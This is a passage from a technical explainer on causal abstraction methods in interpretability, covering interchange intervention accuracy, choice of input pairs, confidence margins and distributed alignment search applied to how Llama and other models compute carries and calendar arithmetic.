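The model also leaves out several steps. Llama reads 27 as one token, but the equations start from separate digits and don't explain how the network gets them. They also don't explain how the network determines that 7 and 4 make at least 10, which it could do by adding them or by having memorised which of the 100 possible pairs of digits do. The equations don't break the calculation of the ones digit or the sum of the tens digits into further steps either. A researcher may leave such steps out, as long as nobody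 later cites the result as an explanation of them.

Mueller and colleagues deliberately leave one step unexplained in their model of multiple-choice questions. The model has a variable for the position of the correct option and a rule that looks up the letter at that position. The position itself comes from a table of correct answers, because they want to study how the network retrieves the letter, not how it knows that, say, a brown box is brown. The model still makes testable predictions. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the third is correct, while the source labels them W to Z and the first is correct. Copying the source's position into the base should give A, the letter of the base's first option. Copying the source's final answer instead should give W.

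A rule can also come from measurements. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues' model predicts a number, namely how far the network's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one. One variable stands for which name belongs to the giver and the other for whether that name came first or second. Each counts as 1 normally and as −1 if a swap has inverted it:

*logit difference = 0.048 + 0.768 × name + 2.005 × position*

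Inverting the name alone should reduce the difference from 2.821 to 1.285, so the right name would still score higher. Inverting the position alone should reduce it to −1.189, so the wrong name would score higher. Mueller and colleagues fitted the formula's three coefficients to the results of swaps in GPT-2 small, so the formula provides a weaker test than the carry rule, whose predictions are fixed before any swaps are run.

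Even a perfect score would not confirm every line of a high-level model. Mueller and colleagues point out that their measure shows how well the swapped variable matches the network, not how well the whole model does. If every swap of the carry gave the predicted answer, the researcher would have good evidence for the carry and its effect on the remaining digits, though another algorithm might pass the same test. The rule for the ones digit would have much less support, because those swaps only check that the ones digit stays the same.

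## Choosing input pairs and scoring agreement

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a site can vary widely depending on which of the 65.6 million possible pairs of base and source inputs the researcher runs.

### The formula

Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an expected value over interventions. For the carry it comes to:

*IIA = sum over all pairs (b, s) of P(b, s) × match(b, s)*

Here *b* is the base and *s* is the source. *match(b, s)* is 1 if the network's answer after the swap equals the counterfactual label, and 0 otherwise, so an answer off by 1 counts as much against the explanation as one off by 50. *P(b, s)* is the probability of picking that pair. If a researcher lists pairs and runs each one once, every listed pair has the same probability, and IIA is the share of pairs that match.

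Researchers don't always state *P*, and it may exist only in the code that generates the pairs. But *P* is part of the claim, because "The site holds the carry, with an IIA of 90%" has no definite meaning until we know which pairs the 90% refers to.

If a high-level model has several variables, researchers must also decide whether to score them separately or jointly. Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap gives the predicted output for every variable. This is stricter than scoring each variable separately. If two variables each fail on a different 10% of pairs, each scores 90% but the joint score is 80%.

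Geiger and colleagues point out that when the base and the source are the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. The swap puts back the activations that were already there, so the network gives its usual answer, and the high-level model gives the correct one. If the researcher has already removed the sums that the network gets wrong, every site scores 100%.

### What a useless site scores

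Nobody would test a site only on identical inputs, but a milder version of the same problem affects random pairs. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 add up to 10 or more. Two random sums therefore have the same carry with probability:

*0.45² + 0.55² = 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505*

When both inputs have the same carry, the carry model predicts no change, so a site that has nothing to do with addition passes. Such a site scores 100% on pairs chosen to have the same carry, 50.5% on random pairs, and 0% on pairs chosen to have different carries.

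The baseline also depends on the input set. If a network correctly answers every sum without a carry but only half of those with one, removing the sums it gets wrong lowers the share with a carry from 45% to 29%. The useless site would then score 59%.

Because of this baseline, scores on random pairs make a site look better than it is. Suppose a site always passes when the carries are the same and passes on a fraction *q* of pairs where they differ. Its score on random pairs is 0.505 + 0.495*q*, so a score of 90% means the swap worked on only 80% of the pairs where it had to change the answer.

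Testing only pairs with different carries removes this problem, but a swap might still damage the site so that the network behaves as if there were no carry. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the network would then answer 81, as predicted, even though the site received no usable information from the source. The table compares such a swap with one that does nothing.

| Carry in base | Carry in source | Share of random pairs | Predicted change | Swap does nothing | Swap erases the carry |
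|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.25% | None | Match | Match |
| 0 | 1 | 24.75% | +10 | No match | No match |
| 1 | 0 | 24.75% | −10 | No match | Match |
| 1 | 1 | 20.25% | None | Match | No match |
| **IIA on random pairs** | | | | **50.5%** | **55%** |

A researcher who tested only pairs in which the base has a carry and the source does not would give the destructive swap a perfect score. Reporting the four rows separately exposes both failures.

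The rows with equal carries are also worth keeping because, when the ones digits differ, they can show that a swap moves something other than the carry. If the site holds the full sum of the ones digits, then with 27 + 64 as the base and 38 + 15 as the source, the swap replaces 11 with 13 and the answer becomes 93, whereas the carry model predicts 91.

### Copying the whole activation

The simplest swap replaces every activation at the site. Mueller and colleagues include it in their benchmark as the "full vector" baseline for methods that select part of the activations.

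Copying activations to change the carry usually changes other things too. If the network is adding 27 and 64 and we copy activations from 18 + 11, the carry model predicts 81. At a late layer, the activations at the last token may already contain the finished answer, so copying them gives 29. At an early layer, copying the activations at the second number might only turn 64 into 11, and the network would then add 27 and 11 and answer 38.

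A swap that always returns the source's answer scores under 1% on random pairs, because it matches the carry model only when the two sums have the same last digit and their tens digits add up to the same total, as with 27 + 64 and 30 + 51. A low score for the full vector therefore doesn't rule out a carry at the site, since the site might hold the carry along with other information.

Mueller and colleagues saw something similar with multiple-choice questions. Copying the full vector worked for some variables at some layers but did poorly on average, because it can't separate the position of the correct option from its letter when both are encoded at the same site.

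### Pairs that separate rival explanations

A good input pair gives a different predicted answer under each explanation the researcher wants to tell apart. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling source inputs can miss crucial cases, and they use multiple-choice questions as an example.

The pair described earlier, with options A to D in the base and W to Z in the source, works because the source changes both the letters and the position of the correct option. Changing only one isn't enough. The third option is correct in the base, so the normal answer is C. If the source keeps the letters A to D but its first option is correct, copying the position and copying the letter both give A. If the source uses W to Z and its third option is correct, copying the letter gives Y, but copying the position leaves the answer at C, which is also the result when the chosen site has no effect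 on the answer.

A source that differs from the base as little as possible is a poor choice, because different swaps can then predict the same answer. For 27 + 64, such a source might be 27 + 62, which has no carry. Swapping the carry gives 81, and so does swapping the remaining digits, because both sums add the same tens digits. Swapping the sum of the ones digits gives 89, and so does swapping the whole sum. With 18 + 11 as the source, those four predictions were all different.

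Random sources work well for distinguishing most of the rivals from the carry model. The table gives the share of random pairs on which each rival predicts the same answer as the carry model.

| Rival explanation | Same prediction as the carry model |
|---|---|
| The swap does nothing | 50.5% |
| The site holds the sum of the ones digits | 10% |
| The site holds the remaining digits | 7.5% |
| The site holds the whole sum | 0.7% |

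Discarding sources that have the same last digit or the same tens-digit total as the base removes the overlap in the last three rows. Sorting pairs by carry deals with the overlap in the first row.

The labels should be computed by running the high-level model, not by hand. In an example by Pîslar and colleagues, the base is (4, 2, 8), the source is (3, 9, 7), and the variable is the sum of the first two numbers. The example gives 3 + 9 as 11 and so predicts 19 after the swap. The correct sum is 12, so the prediction should be 20, and a network that followed the rule exactly would be marked wrong against the printed label.

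The choice of pairs matters differently when researchers use them to learn an alignment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compared curated with shuffled pairs and also varied the target answer in training. Training toward the high-level model's answer helped with curated pairs but hurt with shuffled ones, and curating the pairs helped little without that target.

### Swapping several variables at once

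An interchange intervention can take values from more than one source, as long as each goes to a separate part of the model. Suppose a high-level model has one variable for the carry and another for the ones digit. A researcher could use 27 + 64 as the base, then take a carry of 0 from 18 + 11 and a ones digit of 2 from 40 + 52. Swapping only the carry should give 81, swapping only the ones digit should give 92, and swapping both should give 82. If both single swaps work but the double swap doesn't, the two sites probably interfere with each other.

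Some differences between models appear only when several variables are swapped at once. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give this as a reason to consider interventions on any set of variables, not just on one at a time. For example, a network might store the carry in three places and use the majority value. Swapping any one copy would not change the answer, because the other two would still form a majority. A researcher who tested the sites one by one would conclude that none of them matters, even though swapping all three would change the answer from 91 to 81.

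Joint swaps quickly increase the number of input combinations. In the shape-matching network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, taking both variables from separate sources raises the number from 6,561 to 531,441. For two-digit addition, a base and two sources give about 530 billion combinations. It makes sense to save joint swaps for models that include a hypothesis about how variables combine, or for cases where single swaps fail even though the network must be getting the value from somewhere.

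### The average and the worst case

IIA is an average, but the theory of approximate abstraction started with a worst-case measure. In an exact abstraction, intervening on the detailed model and then translating to the simple model gives the same result as translating first and then intervening. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern measure the distance between the two results for every allowed intervention in every setting and take the largest. If that distance is at most *α*, the simple model is an approximate abstraction to within *α*.

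They leave the choice of distance to the researcher because the right one depends on what the model is for. For the carry, it could be the difference between the network's answer and the predicted one. With that distance, a network that ignores the swap on a single pair out of 65.6 million has a worst case of 10 and an IIA of almost 100%. A network that ignores every swap between inputs with different carries has the same worst case, but its IIA is 50.5%. A network whose answers after the swap are always 1 too high has a worst case of 1 and an IIA of 0%.

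Readers can't tell from the worst case how common the failures are, or from the average how large they are and which pairs they affect. If a site failed on every pair whose base began with a number from 95 to 99 and worked on all others, its IIA would be 94%. From that figure alone, a reader wouldn't know that the explanation is useless for those sums.

A random sample also reveals little about the worst case. If 300 random swaps all succeed, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs fail. But almost 656,000 of the 65.6 million pairs could still fail, and any of those failures could be severe.

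Beckers and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on the worst case alone. Simple models are often meant to ignore rare exceptions. The ideal gas law, for example, covers only gases in equilibrium, and when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider the possibility that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest. One of their definitions therefore averages the error over the different ways of carrying out each intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and then takes the worst average across interventions.

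The carry has two possible interventions, setting it to 0 and setting it to 1, and any source with the right carry can be used to perform one of them. The swap that erases the carry always succeeds when the source has a carry of 0 and never when it has a carry of 1. Its IIA on random pairs is 55%, but the lower of its averages for the two interventions is 0%. Scoring by the lower average seems a good compromise for the carry, since rare pairs can't dominate the result and success in one direction can't make up for failure in the other.

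### Attaching uncertainty to a score

Even when the pairs are well chosen, a sample gives only an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a way to calculate how far off that estimate might be. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how likely each is, and how to score each run from 0 to 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over that population.

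If the researcher fixes the number of runs *n* in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

*margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )*

With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points. If 950 swaps succeed, the true IIA is between 90.7% and 99.3%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,400 swaps.

This margin isn't valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. For that case Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals updated after every run. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all of them contain the true value, however many runs there are, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version spreads the allowed error *δ* over all possible stopping points. After 1,000 swaps its margin is 9.5 points, more than double the earlier margin.

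A second version narrows this by testing each possible value of the true score with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets against that value on each run, using only earlier results to set the stake. If the value is correct, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the method discards every value for which it reaches 20. When the scores vary little, as they do for a site that nearly always succeeds, the method can discard wrong values quickly.

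Asiaee tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Four methods produced smaller versions by reducing its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, 128 or 64. Asiaee swapped internal values between images, in both the original and the smaller network, and counted how often the two networks still predicted the same digit. A swap could replace each unit's value with probability *p*.

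With *p*, the probability of each swap, at 0.1, the best 256-unit version agreed with the original on an estimated 99.0% of swaps. The betting method needed 64 runs to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. With *p* at 0.5, the same version agreed on only 68.9%, and none of the smaller networks reached 90%. Because only *p* had changed, the 99.0% figure is incomplete without it.

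The choice of disagreement measure also mattered, but only for the more severe swaps. Asiaee could not distinguish the results of three measures up to *p* = 0.2. At *p* = 0.5, one measure gave 67.4% and another gave 57.8%, and their intervals didn't overlap.

A second experiment used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Asiaee restored the activations of certain attention heads and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of that preference. After 2,000 prompts, the simple margin was about 7 points, too wide to rank the circuits, and the betting margin was about half a point.

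In 500 runs for each setting, the simple intervals always contained the true value. The betting intervals contained it in 93.0% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting and the confidence level, and this rate was never below the stated confidence level.

The method also allows a researcher to look for failures on purpose. If they draw more swaps of a kind that has failed before, a plain average will be too low, so the method gives those runs less weight. In Asiaee's tests, a sampler that learned from past failures needed more runs than ordinary random sampling. It took a median of 118 runs, compared with 88, to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%. To show that a good one scored at least 90%, it took 3,800 runs, compared with 1,217.

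The guarantee holds only if each run is a fresh draw. If a researcher takes 100 addition problems and runs all 10,000 pairs of them, the results are not independent and the margin will be too small. Testing many sites and reporting the best one inflates the score. Mueller and colleagues' 65% for the carry in Llama came from its best layer, while the average over layers with the same method was 54%. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error by the number of candidate sites. Another is to pick the layer on one set of pairs and score it on new ones.

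None of this shows whether the score measures the right thing. With enough random pairs, a useless site would get a very narrow interval around 50.5%. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from knowing whether it captures the causal structure of interest.

### Stating what the score assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers routinely skip the second problem. They borrow the econometric idea of an identification assumption, a condition that must hold before a measurement can support a causal claim. They name two such assumptions for causal abstraction. The match between the network and the high-level model has to survive intervention, and the search for an alignment has to find a real correspondence rather than create one. They argue that a high IIA doesn't establish either.

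One review of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five presented a score such as faithfulness or alignment as causal support without separating it from the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. The other two kept scores and assumptions separate, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

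Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't measure how common the problem is. Requiring a dedicated section is also strict, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section on assumptions. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions.

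Even so, their proposal is reasonable and takes little effort. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the method's assumptions, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. They concede that such lists could become boilerplate and want reviewers to check for substance.

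### A scoring plan for the carry

For Llama's carry, a researcher could draw 1,000 pairs for each of the four combinations of base carry and source carry, leaving out sources that share the base's last digit or its total for the tens digits. They would fix these numbers and the site before starting, and report a score for each combination. A useless site would score about 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, in the order of the table above.

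With the Hoeffding margin, the researcher would need 993 successes out of 1,000 in each group to claim at least 95% in every group. Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals also work when each score is 0 or 1. With those, about 964 successes per group would be enough.

One assumption is that the swap changes only the carry. The two groups with equal carries test this directly, because their sources have different digits but the answer should stay the same. If many of those answers change, the researcher should withdraw the claim that the site holds only the carry, even if the other two groups score well.

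## Finding the variables inside the network

The researcher must pick a site before scoring the carry, but nobody knows in advance where Llama represents the carry, or whether it does. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at every token each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes many things at once. The researcher has to find the part of one list, if such a part exists, that behaves like the carry when swapped.

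### Why single neurons often fail

A neuron here is one number in such a list. Early searches tried many groups of neurons by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, objected that there are usually too many groups to try, so the search can miss the best one. Even a complete search can fail, because concepts often share neurons and no group may hold one variable alone.

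Their example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output True only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

*h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2*

*h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2*

*output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, read as True if it is above 0*

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. The obvious high-level model stores each input in its own variable and combines the two with AND.

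Suppose we align the first variable with *h1* and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model predicts True, because the swap changes the first value from 0 to 1. In the network, the swap changes *h1* from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves *h2* at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's answer is False.

The swap works if we first undo the rotation:

*y1 = 0.94 × h1 + 0.34 × h2*

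*y2 = −0.34 × h1 + 0.94 × h2*

| | *h1*, *h2* | *y1*, *y2* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | −1.20 (False) |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 0.08 (True) |
| Base with the source's *h1* | 0.60, 0.94 | | −0.26 (False) |
| Base with the source's *y1* | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 0.08 (True) |

After the rotation, *y1* equals the first input and *y2* equals the second, so swapping *y1* gives the predicted answer on all 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping *h1* fails only on the pair in the table, which gives it an IIA of 94%. A researcher who tested only a few pairs might well have accepted *h1*.

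### Distributed alignment search

In a network this small we can read the rotation off the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. For the carry, with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, one training step goes like this:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the activations at the chosen site.
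2. Rotate both lists of activations with the current rotation, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first *k* numbers of the base's rotated list with the source's, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the list back, put it into the run on 27 + 64, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, 81.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that 81 becomes more likely.

Training changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. A rotation loses no information, so rotating the activations and then rotating them back without a swap leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

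Since only *k* directions take part in the swap, researchers can learn those directions and skip the rest of the rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the swap in this shorter form:

*h(new) = h(b) + R × (Rᵀ h(s) − Rᵀ h(b))*

Here *h(b)* and *h(s)* are the activations on the base and the source. The *k* columns of the matrix *R* are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. *Rᵀ h* measures how far the activations extend along each direction, and multiplying by *R* turns the difference between the source and base measurements back into activations. In the two-neuron example, *k* is 1 and *R* is the single column (0.94, 0.34). The measurement is 1 for the source and 0 for the base, so we add (0.94, 0.34) to the base activations (−0.34, 0.94) and get (0.60, 1.28), as before. For a list of 4,096 activations, the full rotation has 16.8 million entries, while *R* with *k* = 8 has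 32,768.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the counterfactual label:

*loss = average over training pairs of −ln p(counterfactual label after the swap)*

If the network gives 81 a probability of 0.30 after the swap, this pair contributes 1.20 to the average. At a probability of 0.90, it contributes 0.11. IIA itself wouldn't work as a loss because a tiny change in the rotation usually changes no answers, so the gradient would usually be zero and gradient descent couldn't improve the rotation.

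Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects, as the hand-built shape network does. In the first layer, they found an alignment with 100% IIA for the same algorithm, while the best alignment using whole neurons reached 73%. These scores are from the training pairs and the best of three runs, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### Why the search needs a high-level model

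Step 5 needs an explanation precise enough to determine what the network should answer after a swap. The carry model gives 81, which serves as the label for training the rotation. The claim that the network "does addition" gives only the ordinary sums, such as 91 for 27 + 64 and 29 for 18 + 11. These labels are enough to train a probe, but not the rotation. The network's own answer after the swap can't serve as the label either, because every rotation would then get a perfect score.

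Rival high-level models give different labels for the same pair of inputs, so a researcher can run DAS once for each model and compare the scores. Geiger and colleagues did this for the network that compares pairs. A rival model, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. So DAS doesn't make every hypothesis fit, although in a very wide network it can raise the score by exploiting random structure.

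Even a perfect score does not show what information the located directions hold. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to a BERT model trained on the sentence pairs with and without "not". At layer 9 they found directions that behaved exactly like the variable for whether one of the changed words entails the other. They then trained a second rotation inside those directions to look for the identity of each word, and it reached an IIA of 97% to 98%. The directions apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, the same check scored at chance, so that network did seem to store whether the objects were equal.

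This check is also necessary for the carry, because directions that pass every carry swap might encode the two ones digits instead, with later layers computing the carry from them. This could happen if the network computed the last digit of the answer from other activations.

### Choosing the site, *k* and the pairs

DAS learns the rotation, but the researcher still chooses the site, the number of directions and the pairs. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues tried two tokens, the second number and the last token of the prompt, at every layer. These are sensible candidates because a language model processes text from left to right and can't compute the carry before it reaches the second number.

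If *k* is too small, the directions may not hold the whole variable. If it is too large, the swap also copies other information, and when *k* equals the full width, the swap copies the whole activation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the researchers tried every *k* up to 8 or 16, depending on the task, and usually got the best score with the largest, so a still larger *k* might have scored higher.

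*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed the search over *k*. Its method, Boundless DAS, gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value the swap uses. Training gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1, and the number of dimensions with weight 1 becomes *k*.

They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was current at the time. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models:

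| Intermediate variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 70% |
| The pair of prices itself | 72% |

With a random rotation, the first two models would score about 50% and the last two about 60%, so the gap between good and bad hypotheses is wider than it looks in the table. When training succeeded, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

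The third choice is which pairs to train on and which to hold back. A rotation with millions of adjustable numbers can fit peculiarities of its training pairs, so only scores on new pairs count as evidence. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment with prices fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with $2.51 and $5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the old prices and 95% on the new ones, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task.

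*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. It has two settings for testing on held-out data, one with new cities in familiar wordings and the other with familiar cities in new wordings.

For the carry, a researcher could put half of the 8,100 sums into a training set, use a quarter to choose the layer and *k*, and score the result on the last quarter. Both the base and the source of each test pair should come from that last quarter. If the researcher split the pairs instead of the sums, the test would include sums already used to train the rotation.

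### Requiring that nothing else changes

Ordinary DAS trains only on whether the swap changes what it should, so it can reward a swap that changes other things too. This is less of a problem for addition, because every answer also contains a digit that the carry shouldn't affect. If swapping the carry turned 91 into 82, the loss would penalise the wrong last digit. But a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" tests only one attribute. If the swap replaced everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo, the model would answer "Asia" and the swap would count as a success.

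RAVEL therefore asks about other attributes as well. After a swap of the continent, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark has two scores and averages them:

*cause = share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the source's value*

*isolation = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute still gets the base's value, averaged over the other attributes*

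*disentangle score = ½ × (cause + isolation)*

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, swapping activations at the last token of each name. As they increased the number of directions from about 1% of the total to about half, the cause score generally rose and the isolation score fell. With ordinary DAS, swapping the directions for a city's continent also changed the model's answer about its time zone 62% of the time.

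Their remedy, multi-task DAS, trains on both demands at once:

*loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes*

The label is the source's value for the target attribute and the base's value for every other attribute. This raised the disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities, such as new cities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new wordings, though it still couldn't separate a city's country from its language.

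The baseline for these scores is about 50%. On prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap that did nothing would score close to 0% on cause and 100% on isolation. A perfect replacement of Paris with Tokyo would also average about 50%, with 100% on cause and close to 0% on isolation. Multi-task DAS is only slightly better than either. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a method covered below, scored 48.6% on new entities, slightly worse than a swap that did nothing.

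The layer matters as well. For a city's country, multi-task DAS had a fairly high cause score at layer 8, but its isolation score was only about 50% there and rose to about 80% by layer 16. A researcher looking only at the cause score could have chosen layer 8, where swapping the country still changes much else about the city.

### How the methods compare

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that find their directions without a high-level model. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Neither method identifies which of its directions represents the carry. Mueller and colleagues selected the directions by training a mask, a set of on-off switches, to match the high-level model's predictions, so these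 methods also needed counterfactual labels.

The table gives the IIA at the best layer. The first four columns are for Llama 3.1 8B and the last is for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Position of the correct option | City's continent | City's country | Carry | Carry (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91% | 83% | 64% | 65% | 35% |
| Mask over neurons | 73% | 80% | 59% | 58% | 43% |
| Mask over principal components | 74% | 74% | 54% | 56% | 44% |
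| Mask over SAE features | 65% | 72% | 57% | 55% | 44% |
| Full vector | 68% | 62% | 53% | 45% | 35% |

DAS scores highest for every variable in Llama, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that builds its directions from the counterfactual labels. The SAE features did no better than plain neurons, even though researchers train SAEs hoping that each feature will stand for one concept. The scores for the city attributes again have a baseline of about 50%, because half of the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change.

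The carry scores are harder to read because of the way Mueller and colleagues chose the sources. Half are random, and the other half target the carry. Their example of a targeted pair has 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. The carry model predicts that the answer will drop from 92 to 82. But 11 + 71 is also 82, so a swap that brought over the source's whole answer would pass. So would a swap of the remaining digits or of the sum of the ones digits. If all the targeted pairs follow this pattern, swaps that don't isolate the carry would score roughly as follows:

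| What the swap does | Random half | Targeted half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 0% | 25% |
| Brings over the whole answer | 1% | 100% | 50% |
| Erases the carry | 55% | 100% | 78% |

The 45% for the full vector in Llama is close to what we would expect from copying a finished answer. DAS scored 65%, so it seems to have isolated something more specific, but a swap that merely destroyed the carry could have scored even higher. Separate scores for adding and removing a carry would show which happened.

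### Finding the site more cheaply

DAS needs a separate training run for every site and every *k*, and a large model has many sites. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down the sites by comparing how the swaps change the output.

Swapping a variable can change the high-level model's output, and swapping the activations at a site can change the network's output probabilities. For example, take the pair 27 + 64 and 18 + 11. If a swap at layer 15 moves probability from 91 to 81, its effect resembles that of swapping the carry. If the probability moves to 29 instead, the effect doesn't resemble the carry's. Recorded over many pairs, these changes form a signature for each variable and each site.

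PLOT then matches the signatures by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Here the distance between a variable and a site is the squared distance between their signatures. This gives a table of weights, in which a high weight marks a promising site. PLOT can do this first for whole layers and then for parts of the chosen layer. The researcher can use the weighted sites for swaps directly, or train DAS only at the chosen layer.

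Chang and colleagues tested this on a small network that adds two four-digit binary numbers. It reads one column at a time, from right to left, and keeps a memory of 16 numbers between columns. The addition has three internal carries, each passing from one column to the next. DAS reached an IIA of 99.1% whether it searched the memory at every step or only at the steps PLOT had picked, but the narrower search took 15.2 seconds instead of 54.7. The best version of PLOT without DAS reached 93.6%. Pairs that change the carry and pairs that don't each count for half of the score, so a useless site would get about 50%.

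This result shows that DAS can find a carry when there is one. But this network had to have a carry, because the memory is its only connection between columns. Llama receives 27 and 64 as whole tokens, and its design doesn't require it to work column by column.

The savings were larger on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Average IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at all 26 layers | 89.6% | 510 minutes |
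| DAS at the layers chosen by PLOT | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone, on principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| Mask over principal components | 85.7% | 15 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are small given that each average varied by two to five points between runs. PLOT makes DAS about 20 times faster, but a simple mask was faster still and did nearly as well. PLOT seems most useful to a researcher who wants the directions that DAS finds but doesn't have time to search every layer.

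### Locating an addition algorithm in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) the researchers used DAS to test a stated algorithm in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which the carry had been so hard to find. They gave it questions such as "What is six months after August?", along with similar ones about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had found that Llama represents the months in a circle, so it might get the answer by moving six places around that circle. The alternative has two steps:

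*sum = number of the month + offset*

*answer = the month that the sum corresponds to, counting past December if necessary*

For August and six, the sum is 8 + 6 = 14, which corresponds to February.

The researchers first located the two inputs, the starting month and the offset. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", swapping the starting month should give December, which is two months after October. The correct answers to the two questions are June and April, so copying a finished answer would not produce December. Swaps of the starting month and of the offset each worked more than 95% of the time at the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, which transforms each token's activations separately. Just after that block, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps of the answer began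 to work. The block apparently combines the two inputs.

These swaps don't show whether the block produces 14 or February, because both lead to the same answer. To find out, the researchers took the activations along the located directions from "six months after August" and inserted them into an ordinary addition prompt. We would expect 14 under the two-step algorithm, and "February" or perhaps 2 if the directions held the finished month. Llama gave the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. The extra 100 was unexpected. It may have appeared because sums of months are always small, so Llama has no need to represent the hundreds digit for them.

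The opposite swap, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, should give February. It worked on months about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly, and it worked at least 40% of the time on all three kinds of question.

Calendar questions are a better test of this algorithm than plain addition. For 27 + 64, the sum is the answer, so swapping the sum and copying the finished answer lead to the same prediction. In a calendar question where the sum is 14, the answer is February, so the two predictions differ.

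The algorithm also helps explain some of Llama's mistakes. When activations from month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", were swapped into addition problems, Llama still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. So Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The researchers then looked at how layer 18 computes the sum and found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block, that write strongly to the directions for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%.

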